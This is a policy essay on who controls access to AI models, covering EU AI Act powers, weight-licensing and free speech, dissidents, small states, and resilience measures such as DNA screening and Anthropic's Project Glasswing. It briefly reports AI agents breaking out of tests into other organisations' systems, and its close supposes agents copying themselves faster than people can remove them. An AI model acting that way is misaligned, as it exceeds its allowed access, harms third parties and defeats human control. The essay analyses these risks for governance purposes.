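Such institutions are hard to keep independent. Asawa and Gonzalez want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund them permanently. They concede that the leading AI companies once set out to do something similar, but brought in for-profit investment because of the cost of research. An institute that relied on those companies for money and model access would find it hard to overrule them. A legal right to inspect the models would make the institute much less dependent.

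A company can also bind itself. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) calls for companies to commit in advance to clear procedures for granting and withdrawing access, partly because a careless withdrawal can harm particular groups of users. This would make decisions more predictable, but the company would still judge whether it had followed its own procedures.

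### Appealing, inspecting and leaving

Some rule-makers are easier to hold to account than others. The table compares four of them on who can challenge a decision, who can check how the control works, and who can leave.

| Who sets the rules | Who can appeal | Who can inspect | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, in its terms of service | The user, mainly to the company itself | The company and the testers it invites | The user, if another model is good enough |
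| A government, by order | Mainly the company | Officials | Foreign users, more easily than the company |
| A regulator under a statute, such as the European Commission | The provider, in court | The regulator and experts it appoints | The provider, by giving up the market |
| A multilateral body | Probably its member states | Inspectors whom the members accept | A member state |

The order that took Fable offline shows how little protection users have when a government acts by letter. The company could negotiate, and got the order lifted after 18 days, but a customer in Canada had no obvious place to complain.

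The European Commission works under a statute, the AI Act, and has had powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another:

1. The Commission can demand technical documents and other information from a provider.
2. If the information is not enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code.
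3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the powers apply wherever the provider is based, and a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks and use its formal powers if those fail. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

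This process is far better than a letter that takes effect the same night, but it mostly protects providers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how a company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain. The complaint must concern Articles 53 to 55, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and systemic risk but don't entitle anyone to use a model. The Commission can take a model away from Europeans, but these articles don't let it make a company serve someone the company has refused.

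It is also unclear how well the Commission will use its powers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the Commission have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An early case involves AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

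A multilateral body could stop any one government from setting the rules alone. Gomes proposes one that would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would check compliance, so that this was not left to rich countries. But a body made up of states may not protect people from their own governments. China is promoting its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. States can also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

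### Licences and free speech

The US Constitution may limit what the government can require of people who want to publish weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused permission under its export rules. According to Lawfare, a federal court held that both his paper and his source code were speech, and that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. A court might treat weights differently, because nobody can read billions of them the way people read source code.

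Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have free-speech protections anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that it was not protected speech, and could hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. Similar rules would suit the release of weights, which nobody can reverse, because the government would have time to make its case before publication but could not delay indefinitely. The rules would protect developers who want to publish weights, but they would not directly help users whom a hosted service has refused.

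### The dissident

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), by Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, describes an imagined dissident who needs AI to plan a protest before dawn. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, and her government can ask for them. The big companies comply with some of these demands to keep doing business. They also usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. The foundation has helped activists build apps for prisoners' families and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

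A right of appeal is of little use to her because the protest will be over before anyone hears the case, and filing an appeal could reveal what she is doing. She has the strongest argument of anyone for an immunity.

An activist may not need her own copy of a model to keep her requests private. In an interview summarised by HRF, Gladstein said activists can already use open-weight models privately through encrypted online services such as Maple and Tinfoil. A developer could offer a closed model in an enclave in the same way, and a human rights group could hand out anonymous credentials so that she could use it without giving her name or a payment card. The developer would then lose much of its ability to see harmful use. Her government might also block the service or press the company to end it.

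Downloaded models have drawbacks too. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants activists need. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads with them. Someone with the weights can try to train this out, but a dissident working alone probably can't.

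Planning a protest does not require a model that can break into a hardened computer network. Society can let dissidents keep modest models that nobody can withdraw, many of which are already public, and make access revocable only for the most dangerous capabilities. This gives up little control. An activist who needs the very best model to defend against a state's hackers would need more than a modest one, and would have to rely on someone vouching for her.

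### The small state

Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over how AI is built, used and governed within their borders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says this was once a niche concern and is now a widely shared priority. Few states can achieve it alone. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%.

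A small state might host its own model in partnership with OpenAI. But The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* reports that every such partnership needs the US government's approval, and after June 2026 a cautious minister would wonder how long that approval would last. Chinese open weights looked safer until October, when Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

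Having two suppliers therefore helps less than it might seem, because governments copy one another. If each supplier had a 10% chance of cutting off a country in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 1% if they decided independently, and higher if one tended to follow the other. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the Chinese controls under discussion in July as mirroring the American ones on Anthropic.

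Weights that the state has already downloaded would survive any such order, and they would be valuable for running a tax office or a school system. But they would become outdated. If the length of task that the leading models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, as in Mozilla's figures, then after a year those models will handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as a saved copy can. The state would also still have to import chips, which might contain an off-switch. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Huawei's approach in telecoms to China's in AI, where the supplier gives away the weights, sells the systems around them and ends up with customers who depend on it.

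A state's needs are more like a business customer's than a dissident's. It wants notice before a service ends, stated reasons and someone neutral to complain to, and it can wait a few weeks for an answer. A treaty could provide these. Several states could also jointly hold the keys to a sealed copy, so that no single government could shut it down. This would require the US or Chinese government to give up the power to cut off foreign users on its own, and neither has offered to. A downloaded copy is worth keeping as a reserve, even for a state that prefers the hosted model.

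### The rival company

A company that wants to build a competing model may ask for access from the firm it hopes to overtake. That firm can cite safety or theft when it refuses, and may be sincere, but it profits from refusing either way. Asawa and Gonzalez's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licences for developers of leading models, and criticises proposals in Congress that would allow open releases only of low-risk models. Asawa and Gonzalez think it naive to take the companies' advice on regulation at face value, though they do not accuse them of bad faith.

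Their opponents have interests too. Gladstein reports that the head of Nvidia announced an open letter in favour of open weights, which more than 150 companies signed. In the copy published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that open-weight models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out servers, so both can gain when the weights are freely available.

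A legal claim would serve a rival company well because, unlike the dissident, it can hire lawyers and wait for a ruling. A law could require a dominant provider to offer competitors the same terms as other customers, as telephone companies often have to, and let a regulator decide whether a refusal was really about safety. It could also require a provider that will not help with a task to refuse openly instead of secretly giving worse results. A signed log of which model and filters handled each request would let the customer check.

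## Governing harm without controlling access

A bank can stop a fraudulent transfer without knowing which AI model wrote the email behind it, or whether any model did. If society could block enough harms this way, it could let AI capability spread, lose the four governing powers over many models, and still govern much of what people do with them. On this view, it is a mistake to argue that wide access must mean losing control, because control over models is different from control over outcomes.

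### Three versions of the idea

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests can never be the main defence, because the model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or for tricking an employee into giving away a password. They would therefore put the main defences in email filters, web browsers, operating systems and staff training.

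They call the broader strategy resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open-weight models. Like Toner, they expect nonproliferation to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they think it would leave society badly prepared if someone leaked a model.

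Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, reached a similar position from a general theory of technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He prefers defences that do not depend on a central authority.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by when they act. Society can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For example, the threat of prosecution might deter someone from forging a recording of an election candidate. If a forgery is made anyway, a broadcaster can check the recording before playing it, and a correction can reach people who heard it. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on AI capabilities, not replace them.

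### How the proposals changed

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin later added a plan in case defences come too slowly. He would begin with legal liability for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. This would require chips with something like licences and off-switches, which engineers have yet to develop, so his plan keeps control over access as a last resort.

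Narayanan and Kapoor have become more worried about the transition. In 2025, they argued that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. A year later, the journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers do not foresee. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they still favoured resilience but accepted that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence. They expected schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and thought that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

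In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They described resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and said they expected highly capable models to remain widely available.

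### From intention to harm

All these proposals treat harm as the end of a chain of events. The table gives examples of what could interrupt two such chains after an attacker has received whatever help a model can give.

| Link | Email fraud | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the means | Identity checks on new bank accounts | Screening of DNA orders, controls on dangerous materials |
| Making the attempt | Email filters and browser warnings | Police work, laboratory security |
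| The first harm | A second login check, a delay on large transfers | Early detection, ventilation, masks |
| Spread and recovery | Freezing stolen money, refunds | Vaccines and treatment |

For harms that add up, such as fraud, the expected total is roughly

attempts × share that succeed × average loss

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI lets criminals send ten times as many fraudulent emails. Defenders respond by halving the share that gets past the filters, the share of recipients who give away a password, the share of stolen passwords that work, and the average loss from each success. The total loss would then be 10/2^4, or 0.625, times what it was, a fall of more than a third despite the extra emails. Defenders could achieve this without knowing who has which model, but the calculation is much less reassuring if a single success would be a catastrophe.

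### Screening DNA orders

Someone who learns from a model how to make a virus still needs to obtain the DNA. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, many of which screen the orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and a person examines any match. The company also checks the customer, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a hosted model, a downloaded model or a textbook.

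Screening of DNA orders has been weak in practice. Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies and that 36 sent them. The fragments were not a working virus, and assembling one takes considerable skill, but better screening would have flagged the orders.

AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, changing their sequences while trying to preserve their function. Screening software missed many of the new versions, but after an update it caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Screening companies can therefore fix a fault that AI has exposed, even when nobody can fix the AI model. The remaining 3% would be a serious gap if an attacker could keep trying, although a flagged order gives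 the company a reason to investigate the customer.

The rules also have to cover every supplier. A US framework from 2024 applied to purchases made with federal research money, which left private buyers free to use a company that did not screen. Machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory create another gap unless they screen too. Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies make all DNA to order would close both gaps, but would hinder ordinary research somewhat.

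Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds using AI. These measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

If these measures fail, the number of people infected before a vaccine arrives depends on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose infections double every five days and a vaccine takes 100 days to arrive. One infection would become about a million in that time (2^20). If ventilation and masks lengthened the doubling time to ten days, one infection would become about a thousand (2^10). Ventilation and masks work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, whereas a vaccine usually has to match its target.

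### Finding the flaws first

Hackers don't need to order anything like DNA, so defenders have to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. They already do this with automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, that anyone can download them, and that they have become a standard defence. During one period of the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

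Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the plan on 7 April 2026, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

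Mozilla, one of the partners, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and scans of open-source software found another 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 had been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic considers its count too low because only some partners answered its survey.

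These are counts of flaws found, and a flaw endangers users until somebody repairs it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Outsiders can follow the open-source part of the project on Anthropic's public dashboard. Openwall (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

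| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if the reports stopped, and each patch would protect only the users who installed it. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the later figures and may not know of every repair.

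The main obstacle to fixing software flaws is human labour. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and in May Anthropic said that some had asked it to send reports of flaws more slowly. Companies that can change their own code move faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a less capable public model. AI can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites research showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

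### Is Glasswing failing?

The security company VulnCheck thinks the results are poor. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with only 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. This comparison is too harsh because most of the findings are candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported to maintainers. The dashboard's total of 629 patches among 5,087 reported flaws is a better measure, though the result is still disappointing.

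Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the dashboard's duplicates as flaws that Anthropic itself had listed twice. Their increase from two to 1,670 in two months therefore does not support VulnCheck's further inference that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

VulnCheck's criticism of the accuracy figures is stronger. Security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 6,376, and Anthropic sent many others to maintainers without that check. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to check 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine. This one project may not be typical.

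Only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic have been used in known attacks. VulnCheck sees this as a reason to doubt the danger, but defenders may have repaired the flaws in time, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier responded to the May results by complaining that Anthropic was withholding the details people need to judge its claims. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before a patch is ready helps attackers, and it has since released details of some of the repaired flaws.

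### When better AI helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), suggest that extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. Software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and better AI gives attackers and defenders the same chance, q, of finding each one. Defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find. If the two sides search independently, the average number of flaws that attackers find and can still use is

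100 × q × (1 − r × q)

The table compares defenders who repair everything they find with defenders who repair 12%, the share of reported open-source flaws that had a known patch in November.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

In this model, if defenders repair every flaw they find, improvements in AI reduce security until both sides find half the flaws, and increase it after that. This turning point exists only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. At Glasswing's 12%, every improvement in AI helps the attackers, though that share may rise because many of the reports were recent, and real programs also acquire new flaws. Money for maintainers may therefore improve security more than another AI model that finds flaws.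 The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from weak infrastructure.

Some attacks may have no turning point at any level of spending. Software has a limited number of flaws, and one patch can protect every copy. A new pathogen, by contrast, could infect billions of people, each of whom would need protection that can't be delivered overnight. An attacker may also be able to choose among many pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.

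Even defences that work may reach poorer places late. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccines became available, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Software patches are cheaper to copy than vaccines, but a rural hospital may have no one to install them, or may depend on a scanner whose maker has gone out of business. Open-weight models help poorer defenders by giving them good tools without a subscription, but they also give the same tools to the criminals who attack hospitals.

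### Whether resilience needs limits on access

Some defences rely on access controls of their own. DNA companies vet their customers, and banks check who opens an account. These checks regulate access to materials and money rather than to models, and may intrude less on ordinary AI users. But Glasswing relied on controlling access to a model, and its head start lasted only until open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 began to catch up.

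Critics of resilience argue that it fails without lasting limits on the most powerful AI. Society would need a defence against every cheap weapon that such AI could design, and might never find one for some of them. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, are an example because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Deterrence works badly when thousands of people have a weapon, because some of them will not fear retaliation. If a weapon needed only common materials, inspectors would have to watch every laboratory, which might require more surveillance than controlling AI would. Once developers have published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them while engineers finish the defences.

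Kapoor and Narayanan reply that limits on AI would also need ever more enforcement, since rivals can match a leading model within months. A government that relied on nonproliferation would have to control open-weight models, then network access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. These controls would restrict companies and users who had harmed nobody. If a breakthrough then made training cheap, a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

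This is a good reason to build defences early, but it does not answer the critics' point about weapons that society cannot defend against. A capability that is hard to control may still be unsafe to release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. If so, past success in adapting to new technology would be weak evidence that society could adapt to superintelligent AI.

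The two strategies can support each other. Limits on access give defenders time, and better defences reduce the number of capabilities that need limits. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could assess whether hospitals, banks and governments can already cope with the worst that people could do with the model. If they can cope with its use for hacking but not for virology, the developer could remove its virology capabilities or delay the release. The assessment would have to include poorly defended places, since the weights would be available to attackers everywhere.

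### With open weights everywhere

Even if everyone could download the best models, courts, companies and public agencies could still reduce some harms, though not eliminate them. They could control fraud, because criminals have to move money through banks, and they could control most attacks on well-maintained software. They could also stop many biological attacks that need specialised DNA or equipment, provided that screening covered all suppliers.

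Harms that occur in private would be harder to govern. Someone could make sexual images of a classmate on a home computer, and nobody else would be involved until the images spread. A court could punish whoever made them, and websites could remove copies, but some of the harm would already have happened. A government that used AI to monitor its critics would pose a different problem, because it would control the police and courts that are supposed to protect them.

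Resilience would not be enough against a weapon that one person could make from ordinary materials and that could kill millions before anyone responded. It would also work poorly against AI agents that could copy themselves between computers faster than people could remove them. Network security might contain some outbreaks, but if the weights were public, people could start new ones. To prevent these harms, society would have to act before the weights were published or limit the computing power available to run the models.
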